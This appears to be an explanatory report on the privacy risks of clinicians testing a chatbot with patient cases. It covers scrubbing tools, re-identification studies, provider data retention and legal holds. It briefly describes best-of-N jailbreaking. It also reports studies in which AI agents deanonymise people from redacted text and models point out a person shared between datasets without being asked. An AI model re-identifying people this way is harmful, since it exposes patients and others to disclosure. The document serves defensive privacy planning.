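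Tools that remove identifiers are especially likely to alter medical terms that look like names. Rorris and colleagues found that their tool, Morpheus, altered 2.8 per cent of the 6,747 clinical details they checked. It almost always left diagnoses and procedures unchanged. Drug names and eponyms (terms named after a person) made up three quarters of the altered details, and Morpheus altered about one eponym in five. Because it inserts realistic substitutes, a reader sees an invented surname in place of the medical term, with no sign of the change.

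Huntington's disease is named after a person, so a tool could mistake "Huntington" for a patient's surname and replace it. The clinicians could then ask the chatbot about a woman whose father died of "Harrison's disease". The chatbot might fail to suggest the right genetic test, and the grader would record a dangerous omission that the clinic had caused. Scrubbing can also inflate the chatbot's score if it removes a confusing detail and makes the case easier. The clinicians therefore need to compare each scrubbed case with the original before they grade the answer.

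### What 98 per cent recall means for 300 cases

Suppose each of the clinic's 300 cases contains ten identifiers, and the tool has a 98 per cent chance of finding each one. If the misses are independent of one another, the chance that it finds all ten in a case is 0.98^10, or about 0.82. About 245 cases would have every identifier removed, and about 55 would keep at least one.

The assumption that misses are independent may be wrong, because a tool that fails to recognise a surname once may well fail every time the name appears. Clustering doesn't change the expected total of 60 missed identifiers out of 3,000, but those 60 could be anything from one identifier in each of 60 cases to every identifier in six cases.

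Morpheus removed 96.6 per cent of the identifiers in Rorris and colleagues' 500 synthetic notes, which contained about 16 identifiers each. If each identifier were missed independently of the others, about 42 per cent of the notes would still contain at least one, which matches the observed share of 42 per cent.

Most of the identifiers left behind were fairly minor. Nearly three quarters concerned the hospital, usually its letterhead. About 10 per cent of notes kept something linked to the patient, typically a month and year or part of an address. Three notes kept a complete item, which was a relative's phone number in two cases and a surname in the third. No note kept the patient's full name or record number. At the same rates, about 31 of the clinic's 300 cases would keep something linked to the patient, and about two would keep a complete phone number or surname. Real notes may be harder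 to clean than synthetic ones, so these figures could be too low.

At 99 per cent recall, about 29 of the 300 cases would keep an identifier. To bring the expected number below one, recall would have to reach about 99.97 per cent, which no tool in these comparisons achieved. But 300 cases are few enough for a colleague to read each one after scrubbing, with a list of the clinic's wards, local employers and nearby towns. People also miss identifiers, as the Houston answer key shows, but they may miss different ones from the software.

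### Why the tool has to run before the text leaves

If a clinician pastes Ingrid Solberg's case into the chatbot and asks it to remove anything that identifies her, the provider receives her name, her record number and the port before the clean version appears. The same is true of any hosted tool, however high its recall, and pasting the clean version into a new chat doesn't undo the disclosure.

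A contract can make it acceptable to send notes to a hosted model. Palacios and colleagues did so under a zero-retention agreement that also prohibited training on the text. HHS says that a healthcare provider may use an outside company to de-identify records only as far as their agreement authorises it. Burkin points out that data use agreements and hospital policies often forbid sending notes to hosted models at all.

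It is simpler to run the tool on the clinic's own machines. OpenAI says Privacy Filter is small enough to run on the user's device, so unfiltered text can stay there. Morpheus took about three seconds per note on an ordinary laptop. At that speed, 300 cases would take less than 20 minutes. Burkin's tool needs a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, which a small clinic may have to buy.

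## Can a scrubbed case be traced back to a person?

Suppose the clinic's software finds every identifier and a colleague reads each case to make sure. Ingrid Solberg's case now describes a 44-year-old woman who works at sea, whose hands jerk and whose father died of Huntington's disease. Someone trying to identify her could guess what the clinicians removed, then look for a person who fits. The clinic's location and the words "works at sea" suggest a nearby port. Her father's obituary might thank a Huntington's charity and name his two children.

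In a linkage attack, the attacker infers hidden attributes from what remains in the text, then matches them against another source that includes names. *Evaluating the risk of patient re-identification from adverse drug event reports* lists several such sources in Canada, including obituaries, the telephone directory and the land registry. The attacker has a name if only one person fits, but needs more information or has to pick one at random if several do.

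The classic re-identification attacks used tables. In work that helped shape the HIPAA rules, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney used public records to find the governor of Massachusetts in a set of medical data. Sweeney also estimated that ZIP code, sex and date of birth could single out 87 per cent of Americans. Weatherhead, Hasan and colleagues (2026) report in *K-anonymity decay in multi-turn clinical large language model conversations* that a later analysis of the same census put the figure at 61 per cent. Free text is harder to match because it has no columns to compare, but a language model can supply them by predicting the value in each column.

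### What a de-identified note still reveals

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, tried this on 222,949 notes from 170,283 patients of NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York. They removed identifiers with Philter, one of the dictionary tools in the comparisons above. Then they trained a small language model to predict six facts from the remaining text: the patient's sex, borough and type of insurance, whether the patient lived in a richer or poorer area, and the year and month of the note. The model got the patient's sex right more than 99.7 per cent of the time. It was much less accurate on the month, but it did better than chance on all six facts, even when trained on a thousand notes.

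For the borough, Jiang and colleagues report an AUC (area under the curve). The AUC for Queens is the chance that the model gives a random patient from Queens a higher score for living there than it gives a random patient from elsewhere. The AUC is 50 for guessing and 100 for a perfect model. The table shows the average across the boroughs, weighted by each borough's share of patients.

| What the model read | AUC for borough |
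|---|---|
| Nothing (guessing) | 50.00 |
| The diagnosis alone | 58.57 |
| The de-identified note | 78.35 |
| The original note, with identifiers | 82.78 |

A diagnosis reveals a little about where someone lives because illnesses cluster by neighbourhood. The rest of the note reveals much more, and removing the identifiers lowered the score by only 4.43 points. Jiang and colleagues conclude that most of the risk comes from material that the Safe Harbor checklist leaves in.

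That may be too strong. Philter misses some identifiers, and NYU Langone has three sites, so a campus name left in the text could point to a patient's borough. Some of the 78.35 may come from identifiers that should have been removed. The diagnosis-only score doesn't have this problem, but it is much closer to guessing. Knowing someone's borough is also far from knowing their name, since Brooklyn alone has more than two million residents.

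### From a guess to a name

To find out how often such predictions lead to the right patient, Jiang and colleagues simulated the matching step. The attacker predicts the six facts, searches a database for every patient who fits, and picks one at random. The chance of success is

P(re-identification) = P(group) × 1/N,

where P(group) is the chance that the right patient is in the matching group, and N is the number of people in it.

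Suppose the predictions for a case like Ingrid Solberg's match 40 patients, and a group chosen this way contains the right patient 12 per cent of the time. The risk of identifying her is then 0.12 × 1/40, or 0.3 per cent. The attacker could accept two or three boroughs instead of one, which would make the group more likely to include her but make her harder to pick out of it. If the group grew to 400 and contained her 60 per cent of the time, the risk would fall to 0.15 per cent.

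Jiang and colleagues tried every combination of narrow and broad predictions. The highest risk they found was 0.34 per cent, about 37 times the best result from always guessing the most common values (0.0091 per cent). They ran the attack on about 17,000 patients whose notes the model had not seen in training. At 0.34 per cent, one guess per patient would produce about 58 correct names and nearly 17,000 wrong ones, and an attacker who picks at random can't easily tell which are correct. The figure is an average, and a patient with an unusual combination of facts would probably fall into a smaller group and face a higher risk.

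The experiment gives the attacker a very large advantage, a database that lists every patient with all six facts. Jiang and colleagues suggest voter lists and data breaches as possible sources. A voter list has addresses and birth dates but not the month of someone's hospital visit, so the attacker would more or less need the hospital's own records. The attacker also needs notes from the same hospital, with the answers attached, to train the model.

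In other respects the attacker was weak. Its model, BERT, dates from 2018 and is tiny by current standards. It predicted only broad facts, didn't use a patient's job or family to choose within the group, and couldn't search the web. Jiang and colleagues call their estimate conservative, which seems fair for an attacker who has the hospital's records and a modern model. For a stranger with neither, 0.34 per cent is probably too high.

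An earlier experiment shows how much the result depends on the database. Morris, Campion and colleagues (2024), in *DIRI*, trained a model to match notes on heart-failure patients at Weill Cornell to a database of several thousand patient profiles. Even after the best of three tools had masked everything it flagged, the model matched 9 per cent of the notes correctly. It identified one patient from age, gender and city because no other patient in the database shared all three. But the profiles held addresses, dates and record numbers, so any identifier the tool missed could reveal the match. The researchers had also selected notes that mentioned many of the details in the profiles. The 9 per cent figure is therefore a useful warning to a hospital checking its own tools, but a poor estimate of what an outsider could do.

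### Using the web as the second source

An attacker without a hospital database can use the public web instead. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, tested this on interviews that Anthropic published in December 2025. An AI interviewer had asked 1,250 professionals how they used AI at work, and Anthropic redacted some details before releasing the transcripts. Li focused on the 125 scientists, whom the interviewer had asked to describe a recent project.

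A language model first picked out 24 interviews that seemed to discuss published work. A second model, with web search, then looked for matching publications and rated its confidence in each match, giving seven a very high rating. Li checked these seven by hand and accepted six. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes.

Finding the publication doesn't always identify the speaker, since a paper may have ten authors. In some of the six cases, though, the match was a thesis, which has only one. In the rejected seventh case, the scientist's project was probably still under review, and Li expects that its publication would make the interview traceable. An unchanged transcript that is safe at release can therefore become identifiable later. Li reported the findings to Anthropic, and the two disagreed over what should happen to the dataset.

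Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, attacked the same interviews with a simpler method. They turned each transcript into a profile and asked an AI agent to identify the person. The agent named 11 of the 33 scientists who had discussed past research, and refused or gave no name for the other 22. The researchers judged nine of the 11 names correct. Nobody outside Anthropic has a list of the real names, so both this count and Li's rest on the researchers' own judgement.

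To test the agent against known answers, Lermen and colleagues collected 338 users of Hacker News (a forum popular with programmers) who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed names, handles and web addresses from summaries of the users' posts, then asked the agent to identify each user. It got 226 right (67 per cent) and 25 wrong, a precision of 90 per cent, and made no guess for most of the rest. Each profile cost between $1 and $4.

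Lermen and colleagues warn against applying the 67 per cent to anonymous accounts in general. People who link their LinkedIn page to a forum account aren't trying to hide, and they may have written more freely about their work than people who are. Researchers can only check the identities of people who have revealed them, so nearly every experiment of this kind has the same bias.

Match rates fall sharply when researchers don't select promising cases. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tested all 1,250 interviews and accepted a match only if the same name came up in at least three of four runs. They matched 43 people, or 3.4 per cent, with a higher rate among scientists than in the other two groups. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, gave an agent 30 ChatGPT conversations that touched on personal matters, with names, email addresses and file paths masked.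 The agent traced one person by combining affiliation, research topic, location and the timing of events. At most 12 people had written the conversations, so the agent traced at least one in 12 of them. They were also members of a research group, so they had public academic records that could help identify them.

### Why masking names does so little

To measure how well defences work, Wen and Li generated 822 synthetic interviews with known answers, based on real people who had answered questions about themselves on Reddit. The best models, with web search, named the right person in 47 to 48 per cent of the interviews. Three models identified the person in 15 to 28 per cent without searching, using what they had learned in training.

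Wen and Li then used a standard tool to mask the names, places and organisations in 143 interviews that at least one model had already traced. At least one model still traced 85.3 per cent of them. Because these interviews were already known to be traceable, the rate can't be generalised to all interviews. The result shows that the identifying information was mostly in ordinary phrases, such as a role, a kind of project and a span of years, which the tool leaves in place.

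Replacing true details with false ones worked better, reducing the models' average success from 75.1 to 34.2 per cent. No model succeeded on 44 of the 143 interviews. The attack sometimes still worked because the editing had missed another passage with the same fact. Some models also flagged the contradictions as transcription errors. If the clinicians change Ingrid Solberg's trade in the record, they therefore have to change every detail that goes with the old one, including the remark that her symptoms are worse on a moving ladder.

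These agents can also tell good guesses from bad ones, which Jiang and colleagues' simulated attacker couldn't do. Wen and Li found that, for the six strongest set-ups, 89 to 97 per cent of the names a model gave with high confidence were right. An attacker working through a thousand transcripts can therefore ignore names given with less confidence.

A model may even link a case to a person without being asked. Ko and colleagues gave models pairs of small invented tables, one with names or customer numbers and one without, that had exactly one person in common. When asked for an ordinary analysis, Claude 4.5 still pointed out the shared person in 46 of 60 tasks, and GPT-5 did so in 8. A privacy instruction reduced this to almost nothing but made the analysis somewhat worse. Giving a model two tables encourages it to compare them, and a patient's case doesn't do that. But if the chatbot the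 clinicians are testing can search the web, it might look up a distinctive case while answering and come across the patient.

### What carries over to patients and clients

The people in these experiments had mostly published papers, posted for years or given public interviews. Most patients have done none of this, and how much a person has made public greatly affects how easily they can be identified. Lermen and colleagues ran another experiment in which they split each Reddit user's activity in two and tried to match the halves. The attack matched 3.1 per cent of users who had mentioned one film in both halves and 48.1 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more. Results also vary by occupation. On average, Wen and Li's models confidently identified 51 per cent of professors but only 6 per cent of actors, who share their credits with large casts. A retired cleaner with diabetes may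 have no public text for an agent to match.

An attacker's guesses are also less reliable when few patients can be found online. Suppose only ten of 1,000 patients can be. An attacker correctly identifies six of the ten and wrongly names 1 per cent of the other 990. That gives about 16 names, of which only six are right. The attacker can demand stronger evidence before naming anyone, and Lermen and colleagues estimate that a careful attack could keep 90 per cent precision even if only one person in 10,000 had a match to find. It would then identify about 9 per cent of the people who could be found. Most patients would be safe from such an attack, but a few with a long public trail would still be at risk.

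Incorrect identifications matter too. If an attacker links a psychiatric history to the wrong schoolteacher, that teacher is harmed, and no amount of care with the real patient's data would have prevented it.

*Evaluating the re-identification risk of a clinical study report* (Branson, Good and colleagues, 2020) is the closest thing to a test on patients, though it predates these agents. An outside team tried to identify 500 American participants in a trial of eye drops by searching social media, death records, voter lists and hospital data. It found six possible matches, all of low confidence, and each took about 24 hours of work. Only social media and death records helped. Some of the co-authors worked for Novartis, whose division had sponsored the trial, or for the company that had anonymised the report, so they had an interest in a reassuring result. The anonymisation also went beyond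 deleting names, as the company had blurred or removed other details until the estimated risk for a participant was at most 0.09. The 24-hour figure is the most dated part of the result. Li's agent needed four minutes, although it was looking for publications, which are much easier to search than patients' lives.

Branson and colleagues also collect older tests in which someone checked whether the suspected matches were correct. One compared 15,000 hospital admission records that met the Safe Harbor standard with a marketing database and found 20 suspected matches, two of which were correct. Another searched Washington State records for hospital patients named in newspaper stories, and eight of its 35 suspected matches were correct. A stranger can learn the patient's name, the injury and the date from a local newspaper story about an accident, even if the patient has never posted anything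 online.

The same goes for a lawyer's or social worker's clients. Lermen and colleagues cite work in which language models did well at identifying people from Wikipedia text but struggled with anonymised court decisions. This is somewhat reassuring, but a reporter may have attended the hearing and published details that could help identify the person.

People who already know the patient can identify them from much less information. In a British exercise that Branson and colleagues describe, participants tried to find people in statistical tables. They were right in 61 per cent of their claims to have found themselves or their family, and in 36 per cent of their claims about neighbours. A case history contains far more recognisable detail than a table. Ingrid Solberg's brother wouldn't need to search. He would see a woman of his sister's age who works at sea, with their father's disease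 and a brother she hasn't told, and he would learn about the appointment from the clinic's appendix. An experiment that counts how many names a stranger can find will not measure this risk.

### How few details it takes

Clinical details quickly narrow down who a patient could be, even when each detail is harmless alone. Weatherhead and colleagues simulated a clinician who describes a patient to a chatbot one detail at a time, without any direct identifiers. They started with age in decades, sex and ethnicity, then added the diagnosis, the main medication and other details. After each detail, they counted how many of 133,262 synthetic patients still matched. By the end, 79.9 per cent of the patients were in a matching group of fewer than five. Reaching a group that small typically took seven details, or four if the rarest came first.

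To identify someone in a group of four, an attacker still needs a source that lists the same details next to names, and the groups would be larger in a bigger population. But the result is a problem for a clinician who checks each message separately, because a test often includes follow-up questions, and a conversation can identify a person even when no single message looks risky.

A clinic can check for this risk before it sends anything. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) proposes a formal method. For each case, a simulated attacker produces a shortlist of patients that includes the right one with a chosen level of confidence. If the list is too short, the data owner withholds the case or removes more detail. Ontario's privacy regulator and the European and Canadian drug agencies use a risk threshold of 0.09, or about one in eleven.

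As a cruder check, a small clinic could count how many of its own patients share the main details of a case, then make those details vaguer until at least a dozen match. Ingrid Solberg might become "a woman in her forties with a physical job and a family history of a movement disorder". The count wouldn't account for what the local paper has printed, and the vaguer details might spoil the test if the clinicians wanted to see whether the chatbot would suggest Huntington's disease from the father's diagnosis.

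### When the answer repeats the details

The chatbot's answer can also contain identifying combinations of details. For *MedPriv-Bench*, Guan, Zhai and colleagues (2026) took published case reports and had a model add invented private details, such as suicidal thoughts, living in a car or holding a prominent job. They then asked nine language models ordinary clinical questions about these patients, such as how to plan a discharge. The share of answers that disclosed at least one added detail ranged from 70 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 98 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2.

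These figures come from an automatic judge that was stricter than human reviewers. In a sample of answers from seven of the models, the judge found a disclosure in 64 per cent and the reviewers in 47 per cent. The questions were also designed so that using the private detail would improve the answer. For example, a doctor planning a discharge needs to know that the patient lives in a car. Guan and colleagues measured how readily a model carries sensitive details from a record into its answer, where a reader who was never meant to see the record may find them. They didn't try to trace those details back to anyone.

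Telling the models to protect privacy helped some more than others. The share of answers that disclosed something fell from 89 to 61 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 but didn't change for Qwen 3.6. The instruction worked best on details that point to a person, such as a prominent job, and less well on mental health and living conditions. Limiting the length of answers helped more. When Guan and colleagues added a 100-word limit to the privacy instruction for GPT-5-nano, the share of answers with a disclosure fell from 55 to 15 per cent, while the usefulness score fell only from 4.88 to 4.53 out of 5.

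The twelve clinicians may not want to shorten the answers, since they are testing what their colleagues would see. They can still keep a detail out of the answers by leaving it out of the prompts. If they publish any of the exchanges, whoever clears the prompts for publication also has to read the answers, because those can reveal identifying details too. For example, a chatbot asked about a woman who works at sea may well suggest that she tell the harbour master, which hints at her job.

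## What happens to a prompt after the provider receives it?

Any identifying detail the clinic fails to remove reaches the provider with the prompt. How long the provider keeps it depends mainly on the type of account and on whether software flags the prompt as possible misuse. The provider usually deletes a business customer's prompts within a month or two, but it can keep a flagged prompt for two years. A court can also order the provider not to delete anything it has stored.

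### Running the model

To answer a prompt, a model first converts the text into large arrays of numbers. With prompt caching, the provider can reuse those numbers if the next prompt begins with the same text. Asking a follow-up question usually means resending the whole conversation, so if the clinicians ask a second question about Ingrid Solberg, the cached part includes her case.

OpenAI may keep the numbers a model computes from a prompt, encrypted, for up to 24 hours on the machine that ran the model, even for customers with zero data retention. Google also limits its cache to 24 hours. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, some Gemini models move cached data to disk when memory runs out, unless the customer turns this off. Zero data retention can therefore still leave some data stored for a day, though such a cache is a small risk compared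 with a readable log.

A chatbot that searches the web can pass details to other systems. A search for the causes of jerking hands in a harbour pilot would reveal Ingrid Solberg's job and symptoms together. When a Gemini model on Google Cloud uses ordinary Google Search, Google stores the search queries for up to three days, without linking them to the customer, and the customer can't turn this storage off. Under Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, which cover a separate service for developers, Google stores the prompt, its context and the answer for 30 days when the model uses search. The clinicians can avoid this by leaving search off, unless they want to test it.

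### How long the text stays

On a personal ChatGPT account, a chat stays until the user deletes it. OpenAI then removes it from its systems within 30 days, according to *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. A temporary chat doesn't appear in the user's history, but OpenAI may still keep a copy for up to 30 days. Claude works in much the same way, and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives the same 30 days after deletion. Google deletes Gemini chats after 18 months by default, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, but users can change this to three months, 36 months or never. If they turn off the setting that saves their activity, Google keeps new chats for 72 hours.

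Most large tests use an API (application programming interface), which lets the tester's own software send prompts and collect answers. OpenAI logs API prompts and answers for up to 30 days to look for misuse. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* says the company deletes API prompts and answers within 30 days. Its *API and data retention* says the company doesn't keep conversation content by default, except with its strongest models. The clinicians would be safer planning for 30 days. Google's *Abuse monitoring* gives a retention period of 55 days for the Gemini API.

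Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through Azure, its cloud service. Singh (2025), a Microsoft employee, says in a reply on Microsoft's support forum (*Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*) that Azure keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days and that OpenAI can't access them.

| Service | Usual storage | If software flags the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal account | Until deleted, then up to 30 days | Longer if needed for security |
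| Claude, personal account | Until deleted, then up to 30 days | Up to 2 years |
| Gemini, personal account | 18 months by default | Up to 3 years if a person reviews it |
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days | Longer if needed to prevent harm |
| Anthropic API | Up to 30 days | Up to 2 years |
| Gemini API | 55 days | Google staff may review it |
| Google Cloud, most Gemini models | Cache of up to 24 hours | Up to 90 days |
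| OpenAI models on Azure | Up to 30 days | Microsoft staff may review it |

These periods cover ordinary text prompts, and some features keep data longer. OpenAI's API feature for running evaluations, which seems well suited to 300 cases, stores its data until the customer deletes it. So does OpenAI's batch service, which processes many prompts together. Anthropic's batch service keeps data for 29 days.

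The Gemini API can also keep a second log for the developer's own use. Google's *Data logging and sharing* says that this log is on by default for one of the two main ways of calling the API. For the other, it is on by default only in projects created since 26 October 2026. The log lasts up to 55 days, which the developer can shorten to seven. But if the clinicians save exchanges as a dataset, perhaps to compare two models later, those copies have no set expiry date.

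A business subscription to a chat product doesn't necessarily shorten these periods. On Anthropic's business plans, conversations stay in the product until someone deletes them. With ChatGPT Enterprise and its university version, Edu, the customer's administrators decide how long to keep conversations, so before the test begins, a clinic could choose a short retention period.

### Why software flags red-team prompts

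Providers run automated classifiers to detect signs of misuse, such as a request for help with a weapon or an attempt to get around a model's safeguards. Red-teamers often make such requests. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* lists attempts to circumvent safety protections as an example of suspicious behaviour. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of "best-of-N jailbreaking", in which someone sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt in the hope that one will work. A red team might use the same method to test how reliably a safeguard holds.

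The twelve clinicians plan to ask realistic questions, so the classifiers may not flag most of their prompts. Prompts about overdoses, self-harm, sexual abuse or illegal drugs are the most likely to be flagged. A clinician might reasonably ask how much of a medicine would be fatal, for example, and a classifier could wrongly flag that as a request for help with suicide. The companies would then keep the most sensitive cases the longest. None of the four companies says how often its software flags medical or red-team prompts, so the clinic can't estimate how many cases this would affect.

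Suppose the clinic sends its 300 cases to Anthropic's API on 1 June 2027 and the software flags 15 of them. The other 285 would be deleted by the beginning of July. The 15 could remain until June 2029, and their classifier scores until June 2034, since Anthropic keeps those for up to seven years. The scores contain far less information than the prompts, but they record that a particular account sent something suspicious.

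OpenAI sets no maximum on how long it can keep API data that it needs to retain longer to protect its services or other people. A fixed limit of two years may be easier to explain to a patient than an open-ended exception, even if OpenAI usually deletes the data sooner.

Flags can also interrupt the test. If a Gemini API customer's use appears to break the rules, Google may contact the customer, limit access or suspend the account. Google's terms for the API also forbid attempts to bypass safety features and any use in clinical practice. The terms don't make an exception for testing a model on past cases, even though this isn't treating patients. Written permission from the provider before the test would settle whether either restriction applies, and the clinicians could also ask how the company will store flagged prompts.

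### Who can read the text

OpenAI allows authorised staff and outside service providers to read content from personal accounts to investigate abuse or a security incident, to provide support, to handle legal matters and, unless the user has opted out, to improve its models. It logs all such access. Anthropic says that its employees can't, by default, read stored conversations with its strongest models. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled process, for example after a classifier flags something, and each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers can't alter.

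Google Cloud's rules for human review of prompts depend on the customer's contract. *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* explains that Google may log suspicious prompts from customers on the standard online terms and have authorised employees read them. Customers with a negotiated Master Agreement are exempt by default. A small clinic on the standard terms would therefore have less protection than a large hospital with a negotiated agreement, even if both sent the same cases.

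Reviewers also read some ordinary Gemini chats to improve Google's products, as contractors do at other companies. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers. This protects the clinician who typed the prompt more than the patient, whose details are still in the text.

### Training and feedback

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't train models on business customers' prompts by default. Personal accounts have a setting that controls this. If a Claude user allows training, Anthropic may keep de-identified chats for up to five years. Deleting a chat keeps it out of future training, but Anthropic doesn't remove it from a training run that has already started or from a finished model.

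Free or discounted access can give a provider more rights to use prompts. Google offers some free use of the Gemini API, and in most countries it may use those prompts to improve its products and let human reviewers read them. Google tells users in its terms not to submit sensitive, confidential or personal information this way. Customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom get the data terms of the paid service even when they pay nothing. Elsewhere, a clinician who tests ten cases for free may have given Google permission to use all ten. Paying customers also give Google the right to use their data if they join its Contributor Tier, which takes up to half off the price of some models.

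Feedback buttons also create copies. A tester who sees a dangerous answer may well click the thumbs-down button. Anthropic keeps data associated with feedback for five years, on both business and personal accounts. On a personal Gemini account with saved activity turned off, feedback can include the last 24 hours of the user's chats, and Google keeps what its reviewers read for up to three years. One click could send Google every case the clinician had discussed that day, including those with good answers. The clinicians can avoid this by recording their grades in the clinic's own scoring sheet and reporting serious faults later with an invented example.

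### What deletion leaves behind

Deleting a ChatGPT conversation doesn't delete a file that the user saved separately, so an uploaded scan or referral letter can remain after the chat is deleted. Deletion also doesn't remove a conversation that OpenAI has already de-identified and separated from the account. If Google's reviewers have read a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes it.

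The company can delete only the data it holds. If the clinicians used a forwarding service to reach several models, that service may have its own log. Outside tools connected to the chatbot may also keep logs. Before the test, the clinicians could list every company that will receive a case and the date each will delete it. They will need this list if a patient later asks where the data went.

### Zero data retention and its exceptions

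Zero data retention prevents most of these copies, but it usually requires the provider's approval. A developer on Google's forum points out in *How to request project-level ZDR for Gemini Developer API* that Google requires approval to use it with the Gemini API but doesn't publish a way to request that approval.

Even after approval, a zero-retention agreement covers only some uses. Anthropic's doesn't apply to its consumer apps, the chat interfaces of its business plans, or the website where developers try out prompts. It covers the API, except for batch processing and file storage. Anthropic doesn't block those features for zero-retention customers, so a tester can use them without seeing an error. OpenAI's agreement doesn't cover its evaluation and batch features either.

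If the twelve clinicians' colleagues will use the chat app, the clinicians should test the app. It has its own instructions, search and memory, so the same model may behave differently through the API. Testing through the API with zero retention would protect the patients better, but the result would be less informative.

The agreements also differ on flagged prompts. Anthropic can keep a flagged exchange for up to two years even under zero retention, so red-teamers get the least protection for the prompts they are most likely to worry about. OpenAI normally keeps no text from zero-retention customers for its staff to review. However, it can withdraw zero retention from a specific customer for particular models, after giving written notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe misuse. It may then store flagged content and have people read it.

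The law requires both companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that, even under zero retention, the company keeps images flagged as possible abuse material so that people can review them. If a clinic tests a model with photographs of children's injuries or rashes, OpenAI could store and examine a legitimate medical image.

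Further restrictions apply to the strongest models. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of storage for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and has since applied the rule to their successors. Anthropic argues that some attacks are visible only across many prompts, so software that checks each prompt once and discards it would miss them. Organisations with strict privacy duties objected. Anthropic's *Covered Models* now describes a temporary option that lets eligible customers use the Fable models with zero retention in their own internal applications.

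Anthropic intends to replace that option with a system described in its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The customer can store the monitoring data in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software searches the data for misuse and sends any warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026.

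OpenAI announced a similar system, Private Safety Processing, in August 2026. Its software looks for patterns across a customer's prompts, and OpenAI staff see only the type and severity of a warning. Either system would keep a hospital's patient cases away from the provider's reviewers while still allowing checks for misuse. But the hospital would then hold a new store of prompts and have to decide who may read it and when to delete it. A clinic with twelve clinicians may not have anyone to do this.

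### When a court wants the logs

A provider's promise to delete data within 30 days does not apply when the law requires the provider to keep it. The New York Times is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement over the use of its articles, and in May 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, in case they contained evidence. This duty to keep records that a court may need is called a legal hold.

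The order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, as well as API customers without zero retention, and it included chats that users had deleted. VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order* reports that users were angry to discover OpenAI still had conversations they thought were gone. The order didn't affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or zero-retention customers, who had no stored data to preserve.

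OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) calls the demand an overreach that conflicted with the company's privacy promises. OpenAI is a party to the case and had an interest in presenting itself as its users' defender, but its account of who was affected is specific. It says that its duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, but that it was still storing some user data from April to September of that year because the Times continued to demand it. According to OpenAI, only a small legal and security team could access this data, which no longer included conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

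If the twelve clinicians had run their test on personal accounts in June 2025 and deleted every chat, OpenAI would still have kept the 300 cases because of the lawsuit, even though neither the clinicians nor the patients were involved in it.

A magistrate judge then ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million de-identified ChatGPT logs. OpenAI had wanted to search the sample and provide only the relevant conversations, but a district judge upheld the order on 5 January 2026. In March, the court ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs.

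De-identification and the court's limits on who may see the logs give these users some protection. But masking does not remove the ordinary details that made the tracing experiments work. Some of the more than 100 million conversations will describe patients, clients or relatives in that kind of detail, and those people are unlikely to learn that their stories were in the sample.

In July 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to sanction OpenAI over its handling of this evidence. They alleged that OpenAI had deleted logs it should have preserved and had too heavily redacted an internal set of about 78 million conversations and samples. These are the plaintiffs' allegations, not findings by the court. The redaction complaint shows how the parties' interests can conflict with those of the people in the logs, because a detail that OpenAI removes to protect someone may be one the plaintiffs want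 to examine.

A court can also make an identified person's conversations public. In December 2026, a judge ordered a ChatGPT user's conversations unsealed in the lawsuits over the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. A clinic's test cases would rarely be as central to a lawsuit as those conversations were, but the order still matters to testers because a court can later unseal documents it has kept confidential. If a patient sued over advice the chatbot had helped shape, the clinic's test results could become evidence, along with the cases next to them in the scoring sheet.

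### Ways to reduce the exposure

Besides scrubbing the cases or using invented ones, the clinicians' main options are to ask the provider for zero retention, use a service that a larger institution has under contract, or run a model on their own machines.

Zero retention gives the best protection against a legal hold on the provider, because a court can't order a company to preserve text it no longer has. It doesn't affect the clinic's own copies. It also depends on the settings, so before sending a real case the clinicians could send an invented one and check that it doesn't appear in any history, log or saved file.

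Twelve clinicians are unlikely to negotiate special terms with Google or Microsoft, but a hospital or university they work with may already have a service with such terms that they could use. Microsoft lets some customers with highly sensitive data apply to change its misuse monitoring so that it doesn't store their prompts for that purpose or have people review them. It warns that this may make abuse detection less accurate. Only managed customers can apply, which generally means organisations with their own Microsoft account team. Patient data may also require a special health-data contract, even with zero retention.

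The contracted version must still resemble the product the clinicians want to assess. An OpenAI model on Azure may be close to the same model on OpenAI's API, but neither is the ChatGPT app. Testing the contracted service is safer and more relevant if the hospital plans to give it to staff, but the results may not apply to staff who will use personal accounts anyway.

A model run locally sends nothing to a provider, so there is no outside log to flag, read or hand over. Testing it can't replace testing a hosted product, but the clinicians can use it to help grade the hosted chatbot's answers, so that a second company doesn't receive a copy of the cases.

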